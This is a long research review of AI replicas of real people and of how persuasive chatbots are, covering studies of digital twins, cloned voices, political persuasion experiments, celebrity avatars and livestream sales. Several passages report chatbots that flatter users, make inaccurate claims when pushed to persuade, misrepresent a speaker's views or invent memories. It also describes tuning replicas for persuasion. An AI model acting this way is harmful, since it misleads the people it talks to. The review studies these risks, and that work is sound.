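The direction of a replica's errors matters as much as their size to someone who talks to it. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the humans they represented. The twins were more inclined than their humans to say that people are fair and can be trusted, more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and tended to answer every factual question correctly. Their average differed significantly from the humans' on 105 of the 164 outcomes, which is a concern for anyone who tests messages on simulated audiences.

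Replicas of very different people could therefore all lean the same way if they run on the same model. This would fit Digital Ray's optimism about the debt and the Himmler replica's regret about the Holocaust, although two anecdotes don't prove it. Richer material about a person seems to weaken this tendency. Park and colleagues' best replicas agreed with their own person 73 per cent of the time and with a generic simulation 64 per cent of the time. But in the money games, the replicas stayed closer to the rational, profit-maximizing choice than real people did, regardless of how much information the model had about each person.

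### Passing as the person

*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), by Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser, was an early test of whether people could recognize a particular person's words. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to pick out Dennett's answer from a set of five. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Experts on Dennett's work were right 51 per cent of the time, well short of the 80 per cent the researchers had predicted, and ordinary participants did little better than guessing.

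Shi and colleagues moved the test to live chat, with judges who knew the source person. They built replicas of 12 people, and 114 participants chatted for three minutes at a time with either the person or a replica. The best fine-tuned model passed as the real person in 44 per cent of chats. The best prompted model, a 2024 version of Claude, passed in 25 per cent, and GPT-4o in only 5 per cent. The real people passed as themselves in only 71 per cent, because judges who expect a trick become suspicious of everybody. A perfect copy would therefore also score about 71 per cent, and the best replica reached about three-fifths of that.

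Even judges who were friends or siblings of the person being imitated struggled to spot the chatbot if they rarely texted with that person. Asking whether they were talking to an AI didn't help either, because the models stayed in character. The judges who did best asked about the present, such as the recent Super Bowl halftime show or where the person was at that moment. A chatbot with web search could now answer the question about the halftime show, but still not the one about the person's location.

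In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, judges ranked a volunteer's real reply to each of 60 prompts alongside the replies of several models, according to how much like him each seemed. Seven judges had been his friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had read a short profile of him. The friends put the real reply first more often than any model's. The strangers preferred the replies of a model that looked up his past messages but had not been fine-tuned to copy his style, a type of model his friends ranked among the worst. The contrast between the two groups is striking, although the experiment is tiny, with one volunteer and 12 judges.

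Wellyanto and colleagues set their replica a harder task, at least in principle. In their Personal Imitation Game, an interrogator chats for up to ten minutes with someone they know, called the target, and an impersonator. The three discuss an assigned problem, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and the interrogator then decides which of the two is the target. The rules forbid personal questions unrelated to the problem.

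The researchers first had ten groups of three friends play without any AI. The interrogators identified their friend in 17 of 30 rounds, or 57 per cent, hardly better than guessing. People often can't tell their friends apart when the subject is an elephant, so the game is a lenient test of a replica.

The replica imitated the paper's lead author. It retrieved messages from an archive of 434,085 that he had sent or received between 2013 and 2024, and also used his autobiography, a personality test and notes on his writing style. Twenty of his friends, who had known him for 2 to 13 years, played without knowing an AI was involved. In 10 rounds, the replica took the author's place while a friend impersonated him, and the interrogator chose the replica as the real author in 7. In another 20 rounds, the replica competed against the author, and the interrogators correctly chose the author in 13.

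These results don't establish that the replica was better at being the author than his friends were, or that it was worse than he was. If interrogators had tossed a coin, ten rounds could have gone in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely ways. Of these, 120 give the replica exactly seven wins, 45 give it eight, ten give it nine and one gives it all ten, for a total of 176. The replica would therefore win at least seven rounds 17 per cent of the time by luck. An equally lopsided result the other way would have impressed the researchers just as much, so the usual test doubles this to 34 per cent. The same calculation for 13 or more out of 20 gives 13 per cent, which doubles to 26 per cent. Scientists conventionally want less than 5 per cent, which would have required 9 wins out of 10, or 15 out of 20.

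The results do not show that the replica was as convincing as the author. Interrogators might plausibly pick the real author anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent of the time, so he may well be much more convincing than his replica. If the true rate were 65 per cent, the researchers would need about 85 rounds to have a good chance of showing that it wasn't luck. The author was also at a disadvantage, because he had to type in two chats at once while a separate copy of the replica ran in each.

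The players' comments are more informative than the score. The replica had the author's tone but overdid it, using too many emojis and saying "Yo bruh" three times. It brought up an Egyptian temple in a New York museum for no apparent reason, and didn't react when someone mentioned a bachelor party in New Orleans that the author had attended. One friend called the replica incompetent and became suspicious when it didn't object, because the real author "would've pushed back". Even so, only 6 of the 20 said afterwards that they had suspected an AI.

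All three chat studies used models from 2024, and current models would probably do better. They would also have to overcome their tendency to be agreeable, which developers often want in an assistant but which may be quite unlike the person being imitated.

Cloned voices already seem good enough to fool people who don't know the speaker. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid found that listeners who heard a real recording and a clone of the same speaker thought both were the same person about 80 per cent of the time. Listeners recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A mother knows her son's voice much better than these listeners knew the speakers, but she might hear the clone over a bad phone line and have no reason to suspect it.

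### How a poor likeness can convince

The largest study of strangers' judgments suggests that a replica can seem more authentic than the person it imitates. In *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026) took 520 answers that 112 public figures had given on *Question Time*, a BBC programme in which a panel answers audience questions. They had GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, impersonate each speaker and answer the same questions, using only what it already knew and the first paragraph of the speaker's Wikipedia article. Then 948 British adults, who didn't know that any of the answers came from an AI, rated how likely it was that the named person had really given each one.

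Raters found the model's imitations of public figures more authentic than the figures' real answers. The gap was large when they saw one answer at a time and small when they saw both versions side by side. Ratings fell when the researchers attributed a real answer to the wrong public figure, so the raters had some idea of what each speaker would say. The model's answers matched that idea better than the speaker's own answers did.

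But raters judged about half of the model's answers to be different in content from the speaker's own, and only about a third to be similar. The researchers looked closely at 50 of the differing pairs and found that in 13 the model had taken a different position from the speaker. At that rate, the model would misrepresent the speaker's position in about 13 per cent of answers across the whole study. The authenticity ratings were almost unrelated to how similar the content was, so they didn't help identify these errors.

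In another 14 of the 50 pairs, the model answered the question and the speaker dodged it. Politicians do dodge questions on live television, but to a reader a clear answer may look more like the politician. Real speakers also hesitate, lose their thread and say "I think" a lot, which the model rarely did. Herbold conceded in 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures* that the comparison was "a bit unfair" to people speaking off the cuff. That explains why the model was more coherent, and perhaps partly why it seemed more authentic. But replicas in ordinary use, such as Digital Ray, have the same advantage, and their fluency could make a wrong answer sound considered.

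A stranger can only compare a replica with their idea of the person, and language models are very good at producing text that fits that idea. Friends also have private memories of the person, and they know how the person argues and when they would take offence. This is a problem for public figures, because almost everyone who talks to their replicas is a stranger in this sense, including fans who feel they know them well. Careful readers can do better, as the Dennett experts did, but even those experts were wrong about half the time.

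People can more easily notice mistakes in a replica of a relative or close friend, but they may not want to look for them. A replica of someone who has died can be comforting despite its errors.

Only the person being imitated can recognize some of a replica's errors. A Scientific American reporter met a replica built from his own two-hour interview with Park's team and found that it didn't speak like him. It correctly guessed that his family had kept dogs when he was a child, which he hadn't mentioned. When he asked about an embarrassing moment, it told him about a college party where he had lost his balance while dancing and fallen onto a table of snacks. This never happened, but a stranger would have had no more reason to doubt it than to doubt the detail about the dogs.

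## How persuasive are chatbots when they imitate no one?

If an hour with Digital Ray, a chatbot replica of Ray Dalio, made someone less worried about government debt, the imitation of Dalio might have had nothing to do with it. The underlying language model can generate arguments for almost any position, and those alone might have changed the person's mind. Experiments on anonymous chatbots, which have no famous name and no history with the user, measure how persuasive a chatbot is without imitating anyone. Only an effect beyond this baseline could be attributed to the identity of the person a replica imitates.

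### Chatbots against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the toughest comparison with humans so far. The researchers ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The persuasive chats typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. They instructed the AIs, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, to persuade by providing information.

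The first human persuaders were 132 ordinary online workers. To find more talented ones, the researchers ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 workers held 9,475 conversations, and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the proposals they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. The debaters competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus that depended on how they did against the AI. A later experiment included 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically already held about 10,000 conversations each.

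| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points and did better than humans on each of the ten proposals. The most persuasive human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

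Moving a slider to report a new attitude requires no sacrifice, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is more certain, but giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than setting up a monthly donation.

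### Slowing the AI down

The researchers let 43 of the debaters try again after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. With the tool, the debaters could argue with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their persuasive effect rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

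Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. So the researchers made some of the AIs wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep to about 51 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points either way.

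This is the study's most informative result, because slowing the AI did not reduce its knowledge. If its advantage had come from better wording or shrewder judgement of people, some of it should have survived. The handicap mostly reduced how much information the AI gave. The number of fact-checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points out of 100, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

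That percentage is high, but it comes from 13 averages, and nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. The handicap changed both speed and length, and a short message leaves less room to explain facts as well as to include them. The counts also don't quite match persuasiveness. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54 per cent, which implies that the coached debaters made fewer than five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive. Each of a good debater's claims may be more persuasive, or debaters may persuade in ways that a count of claims misses.

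Even if quantity is the cause, it could work in several ways. Each fact might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also treat a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. Nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes, so even when the claims are accurate, the persuasion may not be rational.

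This result implies that a faithful replica of someone who texts in short, casual bursts would lack the chatbot's main advantage over a human. An operator who wants to change minds therefore has a reason to make a replica wordier and better informed than the person it imitates.

### More facts, fewer of them true

The theory that chatbots persuade through information came from an even larger study. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults over 707 political positions. They randomly assigned the models different instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Psychological techniques were less effective, and two of them did worse than the instruction simply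 to be persuasive: recasting the issue in terms of the user's moral values, and "deep canvassing", which relies on sympathetic listening. Giving the models information about the user added less than half a point.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believed to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The team also trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. For open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3, and it made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o. A campaign that wanted a persuasive replica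 would therefore not need the largest model or its developer's permission.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. Fact-checks rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims as accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure was only 62 per cent when it was told to use information, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It was also less accurate on average than the older version, though 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move people by about 16 points, or 26 if they disagreed at first, and that 30 per cent of its claims would be inaccurate.

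The false claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But David Rand, a senior author, drew the same conclusion from the study as a whole. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A likelier explanation is that a model that has to keep supplying evidence runs short of good evidence.

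Users are unlikely to notice when a chatbot makes inaccurate claims. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

### Elections and campaign advertisements

Rand was also a senior author of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, which Nature published in December 2025. Before national elections in three countries, chatbots tried to persuade people to support a candidate. In the United States, they moved Donald Trump's supporters almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). In Canada and Poland, they moved opposition supporters by up to ten points. Rand told News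 Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* that about one person in 25 in the United States, and one in ten in Canada and Poland, said they had changed how they intended to vote.

The smaller American effect makes sense if people are harder to persuade about a choice they have heard debated for months. It may also be a better guide than the 13-point average to what a replica could do on a subject its user feels strongly about. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect didn't depend on hiding that aim.

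Here too, the chatbots' fact-based arguments worked better than discussion of the candidates' personalities, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, although the chatbots sometimes got their facts wrong despite instructions to be truthful. The researchers also forbade the chatbots to use facts, to see how much less persuasive they would be. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) object in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, so a drop in persuasion wouldn't prove that the facts had made it persuasive.

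Two experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 19,145 people, are the best evidence against the simple explanation that chatbots persuade by supplying information. The researchers reused the exact instruction that had worked best in the 2025 Science study and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 a little, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20 percentage points to 11. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, not in average ratings. When a language model rated 4,790 of the conversations, heavy use of named sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of mind. Calls to action, such as a suggestion to phone a state representative, had the strongest association.

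A chatbot may suggest phoning a representative because the user is already being persuaded, so the ratings can't establish cause and effect. They also measure how prominent the sources and numbers were, not how many claims the chatbot made. The evidence for GPT-5's loss is stronger because it came from a randomised comparison. Information probably helps most models persuade, but telling them to concentrate on it can make some of them stop doing other things that worked.

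Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with real campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state residents pay, a video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. A conversation takes more of a voter's time than a video, so longer attention may explain part of the difference.

### Trusting an adviser that is always wrong

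The political experiments can't show whether people were right to change their minds, because most of the questions have no agreed answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with known answers. For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, on what day is it half the size it reaches on day ten? The answer is day nine. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science and probability, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. For the first four, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

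In the first experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, which they had been unsure about, 95 per cent switched to the chatbot's answer if the chatbot had always been right, and 61 per cent did so if it had always been wrong. Guessing alone would have led about 40 per cent to switch. In the second experiment, nobody told participants the correct answers, and the chatbot's record made no difference. It persuaded 90 per cent of people if it had always been right and 89 per cent if it had always been wrong.

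In the third experiment, the chatbot had the harder task of talking people out of a correct answer in which they had, on average, 95 per cent confidence. The chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48 per cent of them without feedback, and 21 per cent with it. Far fewer people followed the chatbot when it stated an answer without giving reasons, so much of the effect came from the conversation.

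Trust in the chatbots was high from the start, and people lost it only when they saw evidence of mistakes. They were more willing to trust a chatbot than a person. In the fourth experiment, where participants did get feedback, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83 per cent of conversations and with human advisers in 65 per cent. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised it was an AI. A perfect record also helped GPT-5 far more than it helped the humans, perhaps because people expect software to be consistent, or because the humans often explained correct answers badly.

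Information doesn't fully explain the persuasion here either. Of the tactics that Jones and colleagues tracked, flattery had the strongest association with success, even when they looked only at the chatbot's opening message. But they didn't assign flattery at random, so this doesn't prove that it works. The percentages themselves probably won't carry over to other settings, because the participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates, and physics puzzles suit a fluent explainer better than political disputes do.

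People who consult replicas will probably also lack feedback on the answers they get. Someone who asks Digital Ray about the national debt may wait years to find out whether the answer was right. A founder who takes Lennybot's advice on whom to hire will never learn how the other candidate would have done.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the participants in their three attitude experiments to rate the proposals again, and 2,782 did, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. People from the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, and the researchers found no evidence that those who had talked to the AI gave more than the others.

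Earlier studies followed up sooner and found that more of the effect remained. In the 2025 Science study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and News Central TV reports that about a third did among the American voters. The effect seems to shrink quickly at first, but a little of it lasts for a long time. The lasting part is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers, because few people would remember months later what they were supposed to say. A replica that talks to the same user every week could renew the effect before it faded, but these experiments didn't test that.

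All the participants had agreed to take part in a study, most of them for pay, and people who would never sign up may react differently. The human persuaders were strangers to them, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener already knows and trusts. The software in their experiments also stopped the human persuaders from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. Since speed and length seem to explain the AI's lead, a canvasser with ready-made answers might have closed some of the gap.

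Text also favours the AI, because it can write faster than a human. At an ordinary speaking pace of about 150 words a minute, the AI's average reply would take two minutes to hear, and a human can talk just as fast. A replica with a cloned voice would therefore lose much of its speed advantage over a human caller on the phone, though it could still draw on more facts.

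## Does a known person's identity make a chatbot more persuasive?

Psychologists measured the effect of a source's name long before chatbots existed. In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss described an experiment in which Yale students read articles on topics such as whether an atomic-powered submarine was feasible. Some students read the submarine article under the name of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, while others read the same text credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Across four topics, the articles shifted a net 23 per cent of opinions in their favour when credited to credible sources and 7 per cent when credited to dubious ones. Four weeks later the gap had closed, apparently because students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

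A famous name has less to add to a chatbot than Oppenheimer's name had to add to an article. The students distrusted *Pravda*, the other source in that comparison, but people tend to trust even an unnamed chatbot from the start. Everyone who talks to Digital Ray, the replica of Ray Dalio, also knows that they are talking to a machine and not to Dalio himself.

### Why a name might help, and why it might not

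Someone who can't judge an argument about government debt may reasonably give it more weight because a successful investor believes it. But this is only reasonable if the replica's answers match what the investor believes, and Digital Ray played down a crisis that Dalio has repeatedly warned about.

People may be more receptive to someone they like, even though liking someone is no reason to think their claims are true. Pataranutaporn, Leong and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Generated Virtual Instructors Based on Liked or Admired People Can Improve Motivation*, studied 134 people learning from an AI-generated teacher. As the title indicates, learners could become more motivated when the teacher resembled someone they liked or admired. Being motivated is not the same as agreeing with the teacher, but a motivated learner will at least listen to the whole argument.

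The main reason for doubt is that people may discount what an obvious imitation says. *Why CEOs Should Think Twice Before Using AI to Write Messages*, from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes how researchers tested this at the software company Zapier with a "Wade Bot" trained on the messages and public statements of its chief executive, Wade Foster. *The Wade Test* (Choudhury, 2024) reports that employees correctly identified the bot's answers 59 per cent of the time, slightly better than chance. They rated an answer as less helpful if they believed the bot had written it, even when Foster had. However, some of them may have guessed that an answer came from the bot because it was unhelpful.

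Merely using AI to help write messages also seems to make bosses look less sincere. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* reports that 83 per cent of employees considered a supervisor sincere when AI had helped only a little with a message, but only 40 to 52 per cent did when it had helped a lot. Sincerity matters more in a note of congratulation than in an explanation of a spreadsheet, so the effect probably depends on what the boss is writing.

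The other reason for doubt is that persuasion may depend almost entirely on the arguments, whoever makes them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a study of 5,198 people in which the same persuasive chatbot claimed to be human in some conversations and an AI in others. The difference in its effect was 0.00 scale points immediately and 0.02 after five weeks, neither distinguishable from zero. But people have little more reason to trust a human stranger than a chatbot, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of a known person's identity.

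A 1981 experiment suggests when each side would be right. The psychologists Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman told students about a proposed compulsory exam. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who thought they would have to sit it, while the expertise of the source mattered more to those who thought it would start in ten years, after they had left. People presumably rely on the source when they have little reason to think hard.

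Advertising fits this pattern. In a field experiment on more than 1.8 million consumers, *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* found that revealing that an influencer was AI-generated cut clicks on the advertiser's link by more than 20 per cent. Adverts contain little argument, so viewers who lose interest in the presenter have few other reasons to click. Using a real person's identity may therefore matter more when a replica advertises a product than when it spends 14 minutes defending a policy.

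### Celebrity and expert twins

The closest evidence comes from customer service. In *Celebrity-as-a-Service*, Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with "digital twins", avatars that copy a particular person's identity. Users considered an avatar more capable, benevolent and trustworthy when it resembled a celebrity, and they engaged with it more. This happened whether an AI or a human operated the avatar, even though the celebrity likeness did not improve the service.

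An earlier version of this research, *Celebrity at Your Service*, used a realistic digital copy of the actor Hugh Jackman. Customers who perceived the agent as a celebrity trusted it more, were more willing to use the service, and forgave its mistakes more readily. Telling customers that an AI controlled the agent made them think it was less benevolent but also made them more willing to use it.

The forgiveness is the most worrying part of these results. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people lost trust in a bad adviser only when they saw that its answers were wrong. If a famous face makes people react less strongly to visible mistakes, it weakens the one thing that protected those participants. However, forgiving a digital Hugh Jackman for a botched service request is very different from believing its next false claim. Indiana University's project summary, *Celebrity Digital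 Humans in Customer Service*, acknowledges that the studies raised concerns about manipulation.

Jackman is also a convenient choice because he is widely liked, whereas a replica of a politician would please some users and repel others. Customers don't expect an actor to know anything special about their problem, so the effect can't be due to relevant expertise.

A replica of a famous person also has a face and a voice, which could impress users on their own. Seymour, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared text chatbots with realistic digital humans that did not depict any particular person. Users felt more affinity with the digital humans but otherwise responded to them much as they did to the chatbots. So a celebrity's identity probably adds something beyond the novelty of a talking face.

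Qi, Wang and Tang (2026), in *How Identity Types and Intelligence Levels of Digital Humans Affect Consumer Purchase*, separated fame from expertise by comparing product recommendations from celebrity twins, expert twins and realistic digital humans with invented identities. Recommendations from both kinds of twin were more effective than those from the invented humans. The celebrity twins worked mainly through emotional trust, roughly a feeling of warmth and security. The expert twins also gained cognitive trust, the judgement that someone is competent and reliable.

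These advantages depended on how intelligent the digital human was. When its intelligence was high, experts earned the most cognitive trust, and both experts and celebrities earned more emotional trust than invented humans. When it was low, invented humans earned more emotional trust than the replicas of real people, and identity made no clear difference to cognitive trust. Perhaps people see a stupid answer from a replica of someone they admire as an insult to that person. Replicas built on old or cheap models could therefore do worse with a famous name than without one, though current models are good enough that this may rarely apply.

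### Trust is not the same as persuasion

Yuan and colleagues measured trust and engagement, but a more trusted replica won't necessarily change more minds, as an experiment on the personality expressed in a chatbot's wording shows. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot called Alex, which asked for money for an invented wildlife charity. The researchers varied whether Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. Participants then decided how much of a virtual €10 to donate.

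Donations did not differ reliably among the eight versions. People rated the pessimistic Alexes 0.22 points less trustworthy and 0.37 points less competent than the optimistic ones but, if anything, gave them more money. Yet across all participants, each extra point of trust was associated with giving €0.97 more, and each extra point of competence with giving €0.92 more. If those ratings had caused the donations, the pessimistic versions should have raised about €0.55 less per person (0.22 × €0.97 + 0.37 × €0.92).

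One explanation is that gloomy talk about dying animals makes people generous regardless of Alex. Another is that donating influenced the ratings, since people gave them after deciding on their donations, and someone who has just given away €8 may want to think the fundraiser was trustworthy. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a similar effect in which people persuaded by a language model came to view AI more favourably, while those who resisted liked it less.

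The experiment is a weaker test of an authoritative manner, which many people whom chatbots replicate have. In a check on a separate group, people recognized whether Alex was authoritative or submissive only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for Alex's attitude. Only about a quarter of those who talked to a cheerful, submissive version recognized it as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds like confidence.

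### Luo Yonghao's livestreams

Sales avoid the problem with ratings because customers spend their own money. One example comes from Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur who founded the phone maker Smartisan and later sold goods on livestreams to pay off his debts. On 15 June 2025, an AI avatar of Luo and an avatar co-host presented a livestream on the technology company Baidu's shopping platform. The livestream drew over 13 million views and sold more than 55 million yuan ($7.66 million) of goods, according to TechNode.

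Luo had presented his own first session on the platform on 23 May, and it sold more than 50 million yuan of goods (GMT8 Press, 2025). The avatar sold more than he did overall and in several categories of electronics and food. But Luo sold more per hour, about 12.5 million yuan compared with the avatar's 9 million or so, because his session lasted four hours and the avatar's lasted more than six.

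Even the hourly figures aren't a fair comparison. Both sessions fell within the "618" shopping festival, which ran for 39 days from mid-May to 20 June, according to *2025年618大促变局* (Wang, 2025). The avatar appeared three days before 18 June, the date the festival is named after. Shoppers might have been waiting for the best discounts or might already have spent their money. The second session also had the publicity from the first, and the products and prices probably differed.

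Novelty must also have drawn some viewers, since this was the first time an AI avatar of a leading Chinese influencer had presented an entire livestream. Asia News Network's *In China, digital humans show future of livestreaming e-commerce* (2025) describes an earlier session by an avatar of Liu Qiangdong, founder of the online retailer JD, which drew over 20 million views in its first hour and sold 50 million yuan of goods. Both sessions were launches, so sales from an avatar's fiftieth session would be much more informative.

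Baidu supplied the figures and owned both the platform and the AI model, so it had an interest in presenting the experiment as a success. In a statement on Webull, Make a Friend Holdings, the livestreaming company associated with Luo, reported total sales of over 105 million yuan for the two sessions. This matches Baidu's figures, but the company isn't independent either. The figures are for gross merchandise value, which generally includes orders that customers later cancel or return.

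The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of Luo's identity, because customers saw his face and heard his name in both sessions. It tests whether a copy can replace the original. To measure the effect of his identity, Baidu would have had to run the same show, with the same discounts, using an avatar that nobody recognized.

It is unclear how much the avatar talked with its customers. Baidu said the system generated 97,000 words of product descriptions for the session. If these are Chinese characters, they come to about 270 a minute over six hours, roughly the speed of ordinary speech, which can't have left much time for questions.

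### Digital streamers without a famous face

Yanwen Wang of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues studied digital streamers, which are AI presenters that sell goods on livestreams. The study did not rely on celebrities. According to UBC Sauder's *AI salespeople aren’t better than humans …yet* (2025), the researchers first compared sales of 328 products at a fashion retailer before and after it introduced digital streamers. Digital streamers promoted 72 of the products, humans promoted 74, and the other 182 had no streamer. Humans raised sales significantly, but digital streamers did hardly better than no streamer. The researchers did not choose which products got which presenter, so differences between the products could explain some of the gap.

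Their second study, a randomized experiment with an online grocer, tested improvements to a basic, cartoon-like avatar. Better real-time answers to viewers' questions increased the number of items sold by 25 per cent and revenue by 86 per cent. A lottery for viewers increased items sold by 17 per cent and revenue by 70 per cent. A more human voice and a better appearance helped less, as *Professor LIU Yahui published a paper* (Nanjing Audit University, 2025) also reports. Only the question-and-answer feature made the avatar perform as well as human streamers.

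This study is better evidence than Luo's 55 million yuan, and it suggests that information matters more than identity. A lifelike smile does little to help a shopper who wants to know whether a sauce contains peanuts. But the experiment only improved the appearance of an unknown avatar, so it doesn't show that a famous face would have made no difference. A famous name might also raise sales by attracting more viewers, even if it made each viewer no easier to persuade.

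Livestreams also differ from most replicas in that viewers can read each other's comments. In four online experiments with 1,227 people, *Investigating the Streamer's Halo and Viewer's Bandwagon Effects in Live-stream Sales* (Yun and Meng, 2025) found that negative comments had a stronger effect than a good impression of the streamer. A user alone with a replica has no comments to read. If other people's complaints usually limit a charming seller's influence, a known person's identity could be more persuasive in private conversations with a replica than in livestreams.

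### Faces, voices and fakery

A replica doesn't have to use its source person's exact face. In experiments published in 2008, Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues blended photographs of American voters with photographs of political candidates, without telling the voters. A week before the 2004 presidential election, weak partisans and independents preferred whichever of George W. Bush and John Kerry had been blended with their own face, but strong partisans were not swayed. The effect was greatest for unfamiliar candidates, and party and policy mattered more than facial similarity.

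A video replica could use this technique on each user, given a photograph. It would probably work least well for the people whose replicas are most in demand, because their faces are already well known. The experiments also measured preference for a candidate, and a voter may like a politician's face without accepting his policies.

Copying the source person's manner faithfully may not be the best strategy either. In *Its All in the Personality* (2026), people assembled LEGO models with help from a real instructor and three virtual ones. One virtual instructor had the real instructor's personality profile, one had an "ideal" profile based on research into teaching, and users customized the third. The real instructor was the clearest and got people to work most efficiently, but the idealized and customized virtual instructors gave users a better experience than the virtual copy did. Operators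 who care more about subscriptions than accuracy may therefore choose to offer a slightly improved version of the real person.

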